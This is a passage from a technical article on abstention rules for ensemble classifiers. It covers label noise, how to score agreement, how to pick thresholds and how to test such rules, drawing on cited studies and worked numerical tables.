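The check catches more false agreement when the models contradict themselves more often. When Gorbett and colleagues used the models' plain yes-or-no answers, contradictions accounted for 71% to 98% of false agreement, depending on the dataset. Much of this came from a tendency to say yes to everything, and correcting for that lowered the range to 30% to 78%. For the probes, which they had trained on both claims of each pair, contradictions accounted for only 5% to 39% of false agreement on three of the four datasets.

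The same idea works for other kinds of prediction. A person who reoffends within two years has also reoffended within three. If an ensemble predicts that someone will reoffend within two years but not within three, one of the predictions is wrong, even if the models were unanimous on both. An abstention rule could send such cases to a reviewer, along with those on which the models disagree.

Changing something that shouldn't affect the answer can also help reveal shared errors. Ding rearranged the options in 48 multiple-choice questions and sampled GPT-4.1 again 50 times for each order. The majority answer had the same content in all three orders on only 56% of questions for GPT-4.1 and only 35% for GPT-4.1 mini. Samples drawn with the options in one order can therefore agree because of an option's position. Shuffling the options separately for each sample would turn some of that agreement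 into disagreement that the abstention rule could use.

Where some labels are available, a more accurate model can help find the mistakes that consistency checks miss. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to pick out false claims among those that two probes had both accepted. Given one false and one true claim from a dataset like its training data, the detector ranked the false one as more suspicious about 82% of the time. A more accurate probe, trained only to tell true claims from false ones, did so 90% of the time. On datasets not used in training, the detectors' success rate fell to between 64% and 66%, where 50% is chance. A detector trained on one kind of case therefore needs to be checked against labels again before it is used on another.

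## Checking for noise in the labels and in the cases themselves

Labels are the surest way to find errors that models share, but they can be noisy. The effect of noise on an abstention rule depends on where it comes from:

- Ambiguous cases have outcomes that the inputs don't settle, such as a person with a 60% chance of reoffending.
- Random recording mistakes can affect any record, as when a clerk ticks the wrong box.
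- Systematic labelling mistakes follow a pattern that models can learn, as with the missed reoffenders in COMPAS.

### How each kind affects disagreement

Ensemble members disagree more on ambiguous cases near the decision boundary, where the two labels are about equally likely. Their probability estimates differ slightly, so some fall above 50% and others below. For example, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that 13 language models disagreed with one another much more on texts that human coders had also disagreed about. The vote is wrong nearly half the time near the boundary, so these cases raise u, which favours abstaining.

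But ensemble members can agree even when a case is ambiguous. Suppose 60% of people with a certain record reoffend, and each member predicts whichever label is more common among people with that record in its own, freshly drawn training data.

| People with that record in each member's data | Minority share | Member error | Vote error, very large ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 48.0% | 40% |
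| 5 | 31.7% | 46.3% | 40% |
| 25 | 15.4% | 43.1% | 40% |
| 101 | about 2% | 40.4% | 40% |

With 101 such people, the members almost always agree, but the vote is still wrong 40% of the time. A rule with a self-consistency threshold of 0.75 would abstain with 25 such people but predict with 101. More data would therefore move these cases into the retained set, where they would usually raise v.

Random mistakes in the training labels also raise disagreement if the members memorise them, because each training sample contains different mistakes. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, compared five learning methods that fit noisy training labels almost perfectly, on a task where the lowest possible error was 15%. A single decision tree's predictions depended heavily on the training sample, and its error was 13.1 points above that minimum, compared with 0.5 points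 for a random forest, whose predictions barely depended on the sample. Two such forests would agree on nearly every example and still be wrong on about 15% of them.

Disagreement therefore tracks how far a model's error is above the minimum, rather than the error itself. Models that copy the label of the most similar training record are an exception. Nikolaou shows that two such models disagree exactly as often as each is wrong. For example, two members of the ensemble in the first row of the table disagree 48% of the time.

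Random mistakes don't change which label is more common if they are equally likely in both directions and affect fewer than half of the labels. One-sided mistakes can make the less common true label the more common recorded one. Suppose that 30% of people who reoffend are never caught. Among people whose true chance of reoffending is 60%, only 42% will have a new arrest on record. Ensemble members with enough data will all predict "will not reoffend" for this group, and their vote will be wrong 60% of the time. The members will split over people whose true chance is about 71%, because half of them will have a new arrest on record. One-sided mistakes can therefore add errors, measured against the true labels, to the retained set without adding disagreement there.

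Systematic labelling mistakes can also lower accuracy more than the same number of random ones. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) estimates that 3.5% random label noise lowers a classifier's accuracy by 0.1 points, while 3.5% noise that swaps easily confused options lowers it by 1.3 points.

### When the agreed cases are noisier

Abstaining can be harmful even if the ensemble is unbiased on every case. This happens, for example, when the members disagree on cases that have a clear answer and agree on cases that don't.

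| | Abstained (20% of cases) | Retained (80%) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (n) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Minority share (m) | 0.3 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Member error | 30% | 40% | 38% |
| Vote error | 0% | 40% | 32% |

Abstaining discards the only cases that the vote always gets right, so it raises the vote's error from 32% to 40%. The average member's error rises from 38% to 40%.

A better score could change which cases are kept, but it can't remove the noise in them. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares abstention rules with an ideal rule that accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. Its upper limit on how far a rule falls short of this ideal includes a separate term for noise in the retained set. When Rabanser and Papernot made two artificial classes overlap more, accuracy at a given coverage fell. For a majority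 vote, the error on the retained set can't be lower than the average noise in that set.

Noise doesn't always add errors, though. Domingos points out that more noise lowers error where the prediction isn't the optimal one.

### Labelling the same cases several times

Repeated labels can show where the noise is. If two independent labellers each give a case's less common label with probability n, they disagree on that case with probability 2n(1 − n). If they disagree on 18% of the retained cases, the average n is 10% when every case is equally noisy, and up to 18% when all the disagreement comes from cases where both labels are equally likely.

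Comparing the labellers with the ensemble helps separate ambiguity from model variance. If the labellers agree on a case but the ensemble members don't, the answer is probably clear and the disagreement probably comes from how the members were trained. If the labellers disagree too, the case is probably ambiguous.

Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, made this comparison with eight image classifiers. One of their datasets, FER+, has 3,572 test images of faces, and up to 10 people labelled the emotion in each.

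| | All models agree | Models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| All annotators agree | 815 | 186 |
| Annotators disagree | 1,195 | 1,376 |

The annotators disagreed on 88% of the images on which the models disagreed, but also on 59% of the images on which the models agreed. Model disagreement therefore suggests that an image is ambiguous, but an image can also be ambiguous when the models agree.

On CIFAR-10H, a set of everyday images, annotators disagreed about roughly 60% of the images on which the models agreed. That figure exaggerates the problem, because about 51 annotators labelled each image and a single stray answer counts as disagreement. Anyone using an abstention rule needs to know whether any annotators disagreed with the majority and how many did.

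Labellers can also disagree for reasons other than ambiguity. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found that, when people judged whether labels were right, the judges varied about as much as the items did (standard deviations of 1.08 and 0.97 in its statistical model). The same people should therefore label both the abstained and retained cases, because otherwise a difference between the labellers can look like a difference in noise.

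Collecting more labels may not produce a consensus. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) reviews evidence that disagreement persists as more people rate the same items. Some of this disagreement reflects consistent differences between groups of people. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses information about annotators' backgrounds to remove careless labels while keeping those differences.

Repeated labelling won't reveal a systematic mistake if all the labellers follow the same faulty guideline. Finding the mistake takes an expert or separate evidence, such as a biopsy to check a scan reading. Even an expert can't relabel an outcome that happens only once. The expert can check whether a person reoffended, but not how often that person would have reoffended in the same circumstances.

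### Noise in the test labels

Mistakes in the test labels distort the measured values of u and v. Suppose random mistakes flip each label in a two-class test set with probability ρ, and the true error rate is e. A correct prediction looks wrong if its label is flipped, and a wrong one looks wrong if its label isn't. The measured error is therefore:

(1 − e)ρ + e(1 − ρ) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e

In the earlier 2,000-case example, the vote's error was 32% on the abstained cases and 8% on the retained ones. With ρ at 0.1, the measured errors become 35.6% and 16.4%. The gap shrinks from 24 points to 19.2, but it can't change sign as long as ρ is the same in both sets and below 1/2. However, the measured error on the retained set more than doubles, so someone with a 10% error target would wrongly reject the rule. If ρ is estimated by carefully checking some labels, subtracting it from the measured error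 and dividing by 1 − 2ρ recovers the true rate.

Flips concentrated in one set can reverse the gap. If they affect only the retained cases in this example, the retained set appears to have the higher error once more than 28.6% of its labels are wrong. Labelling mistakes probably concentrate more often in the abstention set, since cases that are hard for models are often hard for labellers too. Suppose the true error is 8% in both sets but 20% of the abstained labels are wrong. The abstention set then appears to have an error of 24.8%, which makes a useless abstention rule look effective.

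One way to check for wrong labels is to have an independent labeller review the test set. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, a language model from a different family disagreed with 37 of 1,065 test labels. The classifier being tested was wrong on 39.9% of those 37 items and on 12.2% of the others, so disputed labels were more common among its apparent mistakes than among its correct answers. But they accounted for only 11% of those mistakes, so wrong labels could explain only a small part of its measured error.

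Random mistakes also make the gap between u and v less certain. When two models are scored on the same test labels, a wrong label affects both scores, and much of its effect cancels out in the difference. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark on the running time and memory use of computer programs, found that ignoring this overstated the uncertainty in the difference between two models by two to three times. The cancellation helps when comparing the vote with a single member on the same cases, but not with u − v, because u and v come from different cases with different labels.

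Systematic labeling mistakes are harder to notice, because a model that has learned them matches the faulty test labels. In *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise*, Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed 40% of the positive labels to negative in data on 62,916 lung cancer patients, then trained a logistic regression on the altered data. Its error was 30.0% against the altered labels and 43.0% against the original ones. An ensemble trained on the altered labels could make many of the same mistakes unanimously, and they would be scored as correct on a test set with similar labels.

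### Retraining on plausible labels

Nagaraj and colleagues also propose a way to find the predictions that label noise makes unreliable. It starts from a noise model, an assumption about how often each kind of label is wrong, and repeats these steps:

1. Calculate the probability that each training label is wrong, and draw a random set of flips from these probabilities.
2. Discard the draw if the proportion of flips is more than 10% above or below what the noise model predicts.
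3. Otherwise, apply the flips and train a model on the resulting plausible labels.

For example, suppose half of all patients die and the records miss 20% of the deaths. Then 60% of patients are labeled "survived", and one in six of those labels is wrong. Each accepted draw changes between 15% and 18.3% of the "survived" labels.

The disagreement score in this study is the share of plausible models whose predictions differ from those of the deployed model, which learned from the recorded labels. If the deployed model predicts survival and every plausible model predicts death, ordinary disagreement among the plausible models is zero, but this score is 100%. The score can therefore reveal a systematic mistake that the deployed model has learned, provided the noise model describes the mistake correctly.

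A second score, called ambiguity in the study, compares each plausible model's prediction with the plausible label from the same draw. Computing it requires a recorded label for the case, but that label can be cheap and noisy.

The researchers tested the ambiguity score on intensive-care patients with cardiogenic shock, after flipping 20% of the positive labels. Using this score to abstain on 40% of patients reduced error on the true labels by 6.6% compared with using one model's predicted probabilities. They tested the disagreement score on experiments to find DNA segments that regulate genes. Using this score to abstain on 20% of the experiments raised the proportion that succeeded by 10.7%, again compared with using predicted probabilities.

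Neither comparison included an ordinary ensemble, so the results don't show that plausible labels work better than bootstrap samples. The hospital test also favoured the method, because the researchers had added the noise themselves and knew its rate.

A similar argument applies to ambiguous cases even if every label is right. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) treats the training labels as one random draw from the outcomes that could have happened. Another draw might have produced an equally justified model with different predictions for some people.

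### Whether disagreement isolates reducible uncertainty

Researchers often divide uncertainty into an epistemic part, which more data would remove, and an aleatoric part, which would remain. They commonly use ensemble disagreement to measure the epistemic part, but recent work suggests that this measure is unreliable.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that disagreement can vanish while epistemic uncertainty remains. In one example, an unknown fact largely determines the outcomes for one group of cases, but all the training data come from another group, whose outcomes are coin flips. No amount of that data reveals the fact, although a few labels from the first group would. Young therefore distinguishes uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce from uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would reduce.

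Young trained ensembles of eight small neural networks on this problem. The true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368 nats (a unit of information), while the ensemble's estimate fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end. The members had all learned to give each label a 50% chance.

That measure compares probabilities, so a rule that counts votes might still abstain here, because tiny differences in probability would put members on opposite sides of 50%. The rule wouldn't abstain if what the members had learned clearly favoured one label.

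Disagreement can also be too high. Young shows that for linear models with more parameters than training examples, doubling the scale of the random starting weights quadruples the variance among members, even with the same data. Irreducible uncertainty can also raise disagreement. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) notes that this can happen with a poor-quality brain scan if the members handle it differently.

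When deciding whether to abstain, total uncertainty matters more than how it splits into aleatoric and epistemic parts, because both parts contribute to a case's expected error. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, warn that using only one part can mislead. Their epistemic measure for zero-one loss is zero whenever the ensemble members agree on the most likely label, however unsure they are. The table gives two cases, each with five members that produce probabilities.

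| Members' probabilities for label A | Minority share | Average probability that A is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 55%, 60%, 60%, 60%, 65% | 0 | 40% |
| 99%, 99%, 99%, 99%, 40% | 0.2 | 12.8% |

A rule that counts votes would reject the second case before the first. If the average probabilities are accurate, it should do the opposite, because the prediction in the first case is about three times as likely to be wrong.

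Measuring the two parts separately can still be useful. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), ensemble disagreement correlated only weakly with prediction errors (0.287), while a separate score that relied on annotators' labels correlated with ambiguity in the data at 0.785.

The two parts also need different fallbacks. If n is 0.4 and the vote is unbiased, a reviewer who sees only the same inputs can't do better than the vote's 40% error. Another medical test might help by adding information that the inputs lack. If the members disagree only because they had too little training data, a reviewer with experience of such cases may do better from the same inputs.

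## Choosing the ensemble, the agreement score and the threshold

Ensemble members can disagree only because of something their designer allowed to vary. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, trained two groups of neural networks on each of seven datasets. The networks in the first group had different random starting weights, and those in the second had training sets that differed by a single record. On German Credit, a small dataset of loan applicants, at least two of 24 networks disagreed on 57% of test cases in the first group and 26% in the second. An applicant could therefore get a unanimous vote from one group and a split vote from the other.

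### What varies between members

| What varies | What a split vote suggests | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by resampling | The prediction depends on which records the sample happened to include | Mistakes that any sample from the same source would cause |
| Random seed | The prediction depends on chance events during training | Dependence on the training sample |
| Architecture or training method | The prediction depends on the designer's choices | Mistakes that come from the data the models share |
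| Repeated sampling from one model | The model's answer varies by chance | Mistakes the model makes every time |

The random seed alone can decide some predictions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 60,000 training runs that differed only by chance. One CIFAR-10 image was classified correctly in 36.2% of them. In fully trained networks, mistakes on different images were almost independent, so a network that got one borderline image right was hardly more likely to get another right.

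An ensemble can find mistakes that come from the training data only if its members were trained on different data. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) paired a standard image classifier with others of similar accuracy and counted the images that only one of the two got right. The count was lowest when only the seed differed, higher when the training settings differed, and higher still with a different architecture, training objective or dataset. The standard classifier was right on 76.5% of images, a model trained on a very different dataset was right on 75.5%, and the two together were right on 83.4%.

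Changing the architecture is a less reliable way to get different mistakes. In *Trivial or impossible* (2021), networks with different architectures shared about as many errors as networks that differed only because of randomness in the graphics hardware. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) found that retraining the same network on restyled versions of its images reduced the overlap in errors more than switching architectures did.

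Bootstrapping is a much milder change, because all the samples come from the same records. However, each sample contains only about 63% of the distinct records, and Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles of bootstrapped neural networks were no more accurate than a single network trained on all the data. For neural networks, varying the seed and training on the full dataset may therefore give a better vote, although the disagreement no longer measures sensitivity to the training sample.

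More variation between models doesn't always make disagreement a better sign of error. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of five language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. Disagreement identified errors best on tasks where the models tended to get the same questions right. It worked worst where the models were right on different questions, because one model's correct answer often differed from the others' wrong answers. It also worked poorly for summaries, since two good summaries can differ.

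Training several large models takes a lot of compute, so some ensembles reuse most of one model. In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026) split each weight matrix of a pretrained model into a set of directions and a strength for each direction. The members share the directions, and each learns its own strengths. This adds less than 1% to the number of parameters. The shared directions can't cause disagreement, however, so if a mistake comes from them, all the members are likely to make it.

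### Four ways to score agreement

In a two-class task where the members output only labels, the choice of score hardly matters, because the minority share, self-consistency and the two scores below all rank examples in the same order. The scores differ when the members output probabilities.

The first of these scores is the entropy of the averaged prediction. If the members' average probability for a label is p, the entropy is:

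H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

It is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest, at 0.693, when p is 1/2. The other score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the members' probabilities are from one another. It equals the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average of the members' own entropies. Rearranging this gives:

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the members + divergence

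Entropy therefore already includes disagreement. It also includes the uncertainty in each member's own prediction, which the divergence subtracts. The first two rows of the table are the earlier cases, with five members each, and the third is new. The last column assumes that the average probability is accurate.

| Members' probabilities for label A | Minority share | Self-consistency | Entropy | Divergence | Chance that A is wrong |
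|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55%, 60%, 60%, 60%, 65% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.673 | 0.002 | 40% |
| 99%, 99%, 99%, 99%, 40% | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.383 | 0.203 | 12.8% |
| 45%, 45%, 55%, 55%, 55% | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.693 | 0.005 | 49% |

Only entropy ranks these cases by their chance of error. The divergence is by far the highest for the second case, which is the safest to predict on. The minority share correctly ranks the third case as the riskiest, but it again reverses the other two.

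With more than two classes, entropy can also rank cases wrongly. Suppose the average probabilities in one case are 50% for each of two labels. In a second case, they are 60% for one label and 10% for each of four others. The second case has higher entropy (1.23 versus 0.69), yet its prediction is less likely to be wrong. Hofman and colleagues show that a score for abstaining should match the loss that matters for the task. When all mistakes are equally bad, the matching score is one minus the highest average probability, which is 0.5 in the first case and 0.4 in the second.

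A threshold on the divergence also depends on the size of the ensemble. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports a finding that small ensembles underestimate the divergence, which it calls mutual information. When the members' predictions are close together, three members give on average about two-thirds of a very large ensemble's value. This barely affects how cases rank within one ensemble, but a threshold chosen with three members would lead to more abstentions with 50.

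### Does disagreement add anything to entropy?

Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, compared divergence and entropy as scores for choosing which cases to review. Their motivating example is a team that can check only a few of the videos a deepfake detector has labelled. They kept the ensemble's labels fixed and changed only the order of the cases, so any difference in the number of errors caught came from the score.

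In their model, each member outputs a logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of one label. The logit has three parts:

- a signal that points to the true label;
- ambiguity that all members share, with variance s²;
- noise specific to that member, with variance τ².

In "shifted" cases, the members' own noise, τ, is larger than in ordinary ones. If τ is the same for every case, the average logit contains all the available information about errors. If τ varies, more scatter at the same average logit means a higher chance of error, because the case is more likely to be shifted.

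Adding members makes it easier to tell which cases are shifted, but also makes this less useful. The members' own noise affects the label only through its average, and averaging over M members reduces its variance to τ²/M. Bernardino and Aparicio prove that, at a given average logit, the chance of error on a shifted case exceeds that on an ordinary one by at most:

0.23(τ₁² − τ₀²) / (M s²)

Here τ₁ applies to shifted cases and τ₀ to ordinary ones. The extra information that scatter gives about errors therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/M, where M is the number of ensemble members. In one reported setting, s is 0.5, τ₀ is 0.3 and τ₁ is 0.9, so the bound is 22 percentage points with three members and 1.3 with 50.

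The next table applies their formulas to an ensemble of 50 in this setting. The last two columns give the approximate values for a large ensemble.

| Type of case | Average logit | Chance of error | Minority share | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, close | 0.1 | 31% | 37% | 0.01 |
| Shifted, close | 0.1 | 32% | 46% | 0.08 |
| Ordinary, clearer | 0.5 | 1.9% | 5% | 0.01 |
| Shifted, clearer | 0.5 | 2.3% | 29% | 0.08 |

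The divergence mostly separates shifted cases from ordinary ones, and whether a case is shifted hardly affects the chance of error here. Ranking by divergence would send the last case to a reviewer before the first, although the ensemble is more than ten times as likely to be wrong on the first. The minority share does better because it is high for both close cases. But a rule that abstains when 15% of members disagree with the majority would still reject the last case, on which the ensemble is right almost 98% of the time.

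Bernardino and Aparicio then simulated ensembles of 3 to 50 members at five ratios of τ₁ to τ₀, with 200 repetitions of each of the 40 combinations. A reviewer could check 10% of cases. In every combination, ranking cases by divergence alone caught a smaller share of the ensemble's errors than ranking them by entropy, by 13 to 65 percentage points. When τ₁ was six times τ₀, the gap grew from 13 points with three members to 57 points with 50 members.

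They also tried to improve on entropy by adding information about scatter. A score derived from their theory caught at most 3.7 points more errors than entropy did. At the largest ratio, its gain fell from 3.4 points with three members to 0.8 with 50. A simpler combination, which they fitted to labelled cases, improved little on entropy and was sometimes worse.

The size of the loss depends on the setting. In a harder version of the task, where the ensemble was wrong on 11% to 15% of cases, the share of errors caught was 12 to 21 percentage points lower with divergence than with entropy. The simulation includes no trained models, and its ensemble members share no systematic errors. The proofs cover an ensemble that averages logits, while the simulated one averages probabilities, and the two can choose different labels. For example, logits of 3, 3 and −7 have a negative average, but the corresponding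 probabilities average 64%.

### Evidence from trained models

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) similarly divides the uncertainty of an ensemble of trained neural networks into the members' average uncertainty and their diversity, the variance of their predicted probabilities. Diversity was higher on images from unfamiliar datasets, and earlier researchers had taken this as a special benefit of ensembles. But among images on which the individual members were equally uncertain, diversity was almost the same for familiar and unfamiliar ones.

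Abe and colleagues also found that a single larger network could match an ensemble of four small ones. Both had nearly the same squared error on the predicted probabilities, and both improved on a single small network for mostly the same images (correlation 0.81). They conclude that a well-chosen single network can provide any benefit an ensemble has in uncertainty or robustness, though they add that such a network can be hard to train. They did not test an abstention rule, and they caution that their results may not apply to random forests. Still, anyone considering an ensemble only to abstain should first try abstaining on one good network's least confident predictions, which takes much less compute.

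Some results for language models look more favourable to disagreement. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one model answer questions and measured how improbable each answer was under a second model. They then tested how often a randomly chosen wrong answer scored higher than a randomly chosen right one. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it did so 73% of the time, compared with 59% when the score was the first model's own entropy. But when Llama-3-8B answered trivia questions and Qwen2.5-7B scored the answers, the second model's score was higher for the wrong answer only 77% of the time, compared with 89% for a score based on the first model's own probabilities.

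Hamidieh and colleagues compared disagreement on its own with a total score that includes it. One score measures how much a model's answers vary when it is sampled repeatedly. Another measures how much further its answers are from those of other models. They averaged the error on retained answers over all levels of coverage, so lower values are better. The table shows three of their ten tasks.

| Task | Variation within one model | Extra disagreement between models | Sum of the two |
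|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 0.254 | 0.343 | 0.208 |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several facts) | 0.304 | 0.257 | 0.206 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.391 | 0.441 | 0.335 |

Disagreement between models did worse than variation within one model on seven of the ten tasks, but the sum of the two did best on all ten. Disagreement was most useful when a model gave the same answer every time, since wrong answers then differed more from other models' answers than right ones did. The gains were small when the rule seldom abstained. At 90% coverage, the sum raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 64.9% to 66.9% but did slightly worse than variation within one model on several other tasks.

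These results are compatible with Bernardino and Aparicio's. Gorbett and Jana compared a second model with the first model's own uncertainty, whereas the entropy of an averaged prediction already takes every member into account. The sum used by Hamidieh and colleagues also combines uncertainty within a model with disagreement between models. Both studies suggest that other models add information, but neither supports using disagreement alone when members' probabilities are available.

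For language models that return only text, the vote count may be the most practical score. Ding compared it with the model's stated confidence and with the probability the model gave to its answer being true. On 50 GPQA questions, the vote count had a correlation of 0.31 with whether GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer was right, compared with 0.21 and 0.19 for the other two scores. The sample was too small to establish which was best.

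### Turning a threshold into votes

In a large two-class ensemble, a self-consistency threshold κ allows a minority share of up to:

m = (1 − √(2κ − 1)) / 2

At the threshold of 0.75 that Cooper and colleagues use, an ensemble abstains when more than about 14.6% of its members dissent, so an ensemble of 101 abstains once there are 15 dissenters. The rule is stricter than "75% agreement" may sound, because at least 85% of members have to vote for the same label.

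| Self-consistency threshold | Largest minority share allowed | Most dissenters allowed among 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 27.6% | 27 |
| 0.75 | 14.6% | 14 |
| 0.90 | 5.3% | 5 |
| 0.95 | 2.6% | 2 |

Some authors define agreement as the majority's share of the votes. When Ding reports at least 80% agreement, up to 20% of the samples may differ from the majority, whereas with a self-consistency of 0.8 at most 11% can differ.

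Black and colleagues use a different rule, which abstains only when the ensemble can't reliably identify the majority label. They imagine training every model that the same process could produce and call the most common prediction among those models the mode. For a new case, their selective ensemble does the following:

1. Count the votes for the two most popular labels.
2. Calculate how likely a split at least this uneven would be if both labels were equally common among all possible models. This is a two-sided binomial test.
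3. If that probability is at most α, which they set at 0.05, predict the leading label. Otherwise abstain.

The probability of predicting a label other than the mode is provably at most α for every case. This guarantees consistency but not accuracy, because the mode can be wrong.

The two rules behave very differently as the ensemble grows. For a two-class task, the next table shows the maximum number of dissenting models each rule allows and the chance that each rule makes a prediction when 60% of all possible models favour one label and 40% favour the other.

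| Members | Dissenters allowed, self-consistency of 0.75 | Dissenters allowed, binomial test | Chance of predicting, self-consistency | Chance of predicting, binomial test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | Always abstains | 9% | 0% |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 2 | 5 | 0.4% | 13% |
| 101 | 14 | 40 | under 0.1% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 146 | 468 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

With five members, the test always abstains because even a unanimous vote has a probability of 6.25% under an even split. With 1,000 members, it almost always predicts on a 60/40 split because the majority is then clear. The self-consistency rule almost always abstains on that split with any ensemble of 20 or more, since adding members doesn't make them agree. Cooper and colleagues argue that Black and colleagues' method therefore doesn't address the arbitrariness of individual models. That objection matters if a decision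 is unfair whenever another equally good model might have reversed it, but it matters less to someone who will use the ensemble's vote, which is stable at 60/40 once the ensemble is large.

The binomial test can still lower the vote's error. Black and colleagues' ensembles, whose 20 members differed only in their random seeds, abstained on 16.5% of cases in German Credit and 2.4% in Adult, an income dataset. Their accuracy figures imply that error fell from 25.3% to 20.5% on German Credit and from 15.8% to 15.0% on Adult, and that the vote would have been wrong on about half of the abstained cases in each dataset. The density argument predicts this error rate for nearly even splits.

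So the test suits someone who has a small ensemble and mainly wants to avoid predictions that a few more members would reverse. A fixed threshold leads to abstaining on more cases, including many where extra members would only confirm the vote. That threshold, like any cutoff on agreement, has to be chosen using labelled cases. Black and colleagues' α can't replace that step, because setting it to 5% limits the chance of missing the mode, not the chance that the prediction is wrong.

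### Bagging before measuring agreement

A self-consistency rule can abstain very often when single models are unstable. For random forests on COMPAS, Cooper and colleagues report that almost half of the test cases fall below the 0.75 threshold. They therefore also propose "super ensembling", in which every member is itself an ensemble:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the training data.
2. Resample that sample several times and train a model on each result.
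3. Take the majority vote of those models, without abstaining. This vote counts as one member's prediction.
4. Repeat the first three steps for each of the 101 members, then apply the usual self-consistency threshold to their predictions.

The inner votes remove much of the models' variance before the outer rule measures agreement. Suppose 60% of single models predict "will reoffend" for someone, and the models within each member are independent.

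| Models in each member | Members that predict "will reoffend" | Self-consistency | Decision at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.52 | Abstain |
| 5 | 68.3% | 0.57 | Abstain |
| 25 | 84.6% | 0.74 | Abstain |
| 101 | about 98% | about 0.96 | Predict |

In practice, agreement rises more slowly because the models within a member all come from the same bootstrap sample. The method also takes a lot of compute, since an ensemble of 101 members with 101 models each requires training 10,201 models.

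Super ensembling abstains less than simple ensembling because it measures whether two bagged ensembles would agree, rather than two single models. If 60% of single models are wrong about someone, nearly all the bagged ensembles will be wrong too, so the super version outputs a wrong prediction where the simple version would have abstained. Cooper and colleagues therefore expect super ensembling to abstain less but possibly make more errors on the cases it does predict.

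The choice between them depends on what a court would use without the rule. If it would use one model, disagreement among single models shows how far the outcome depends on which model it happens to use. If it would use a bagged ensemble, much of that disagreement would never affect anyone, so agreement between bagged ensembles is the more relevant measure.

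## Testing the rule on labelled examples

A fair test of an abstention rule needs two sets of labelled examples that played no part in training. The steps are:

1. Choose the threshold on one set and then leave it alone.
2. Apply the rule to the other set and find the vote's error on the abstained examples (u) and on the retained ones (v).
3. Compare v with the vote's error on the whole test set, not with the error of a single model.
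4. Calculate a confidence interval for u − v.
5. Check how well random abstention and abstention on low confidence do at the same coverage.
6. Repeat the counts for each subgroup and each kind of mistake that matters.

The examples used to choose the threshold have to be separate from those used to test it, because some thresholds look good by luck. Someone who tries 20 thresholds and reports the best result on the same examples will overstate the gain.

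In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) used separate images for training, choosing thresholds and testing. They had 5,000 images and ran the procedure five times, each time holding back a different 1,000 for testing. Of the other 4,000, they used 3,000 for training, 400 to decide when to stop training, 200 to adjust the predicted probabilities and 400 to choose thresholds. Their target was for at least 98% of the images the system marked as not needing a biopsy to be benign. On the test images, the average was 97.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points across the five runs. The share of images sent to a radiologist ranged from 22.9% to 39.3%, so 400 images were too few to set the thresholds precisely.

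### An interval for the difference in error

In the 2,000-case example, the vote is wrong on 32% of the 300 abstained cases and 8% of the 1,700 retained ones. With U and V as the sizes of the two sets, the standard error of the difference is:

√( u(1 − u)/U + v(1 − v)/V )

The standard error is 2.8 points. The estimate of u − v is 24 points, with a 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either side) from 18.6 to 29.4. Under random abstention the true difference would be zero, which is far outside this interval, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Multiplying the interval by the abstention rate of 0.15 gives a fall in the error rate of between 2.8 and 4.4 points.

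About 94% of the variance comes from the abstained cases, because there are so few of them. So when labels are expensive, it helps to label more abstained cases than a random sample would contain. The table uses the same assumed error rates throughout.

| Labelled cases | 95% interval for u − v |
|---|---|
| 2,000 at random | 18.6 to 29.4 points |
| 500 at random | 13.1 to 34.9 points |
| 200 at random | 6.8 to 41.2 points |
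| 100 at random | −0.3 to 48.3 points |
| 100 abstained and 100 retained | 13.4 to 34.6 points |

Labelling 100 cases from each set is about as informative as labelling 500 at random. Such a sample doesn't contain the two sets in their true proportions, so the overall error has to be calculated as a·u + (1 − a)·v. This is easy because finding a doesn't require labels.

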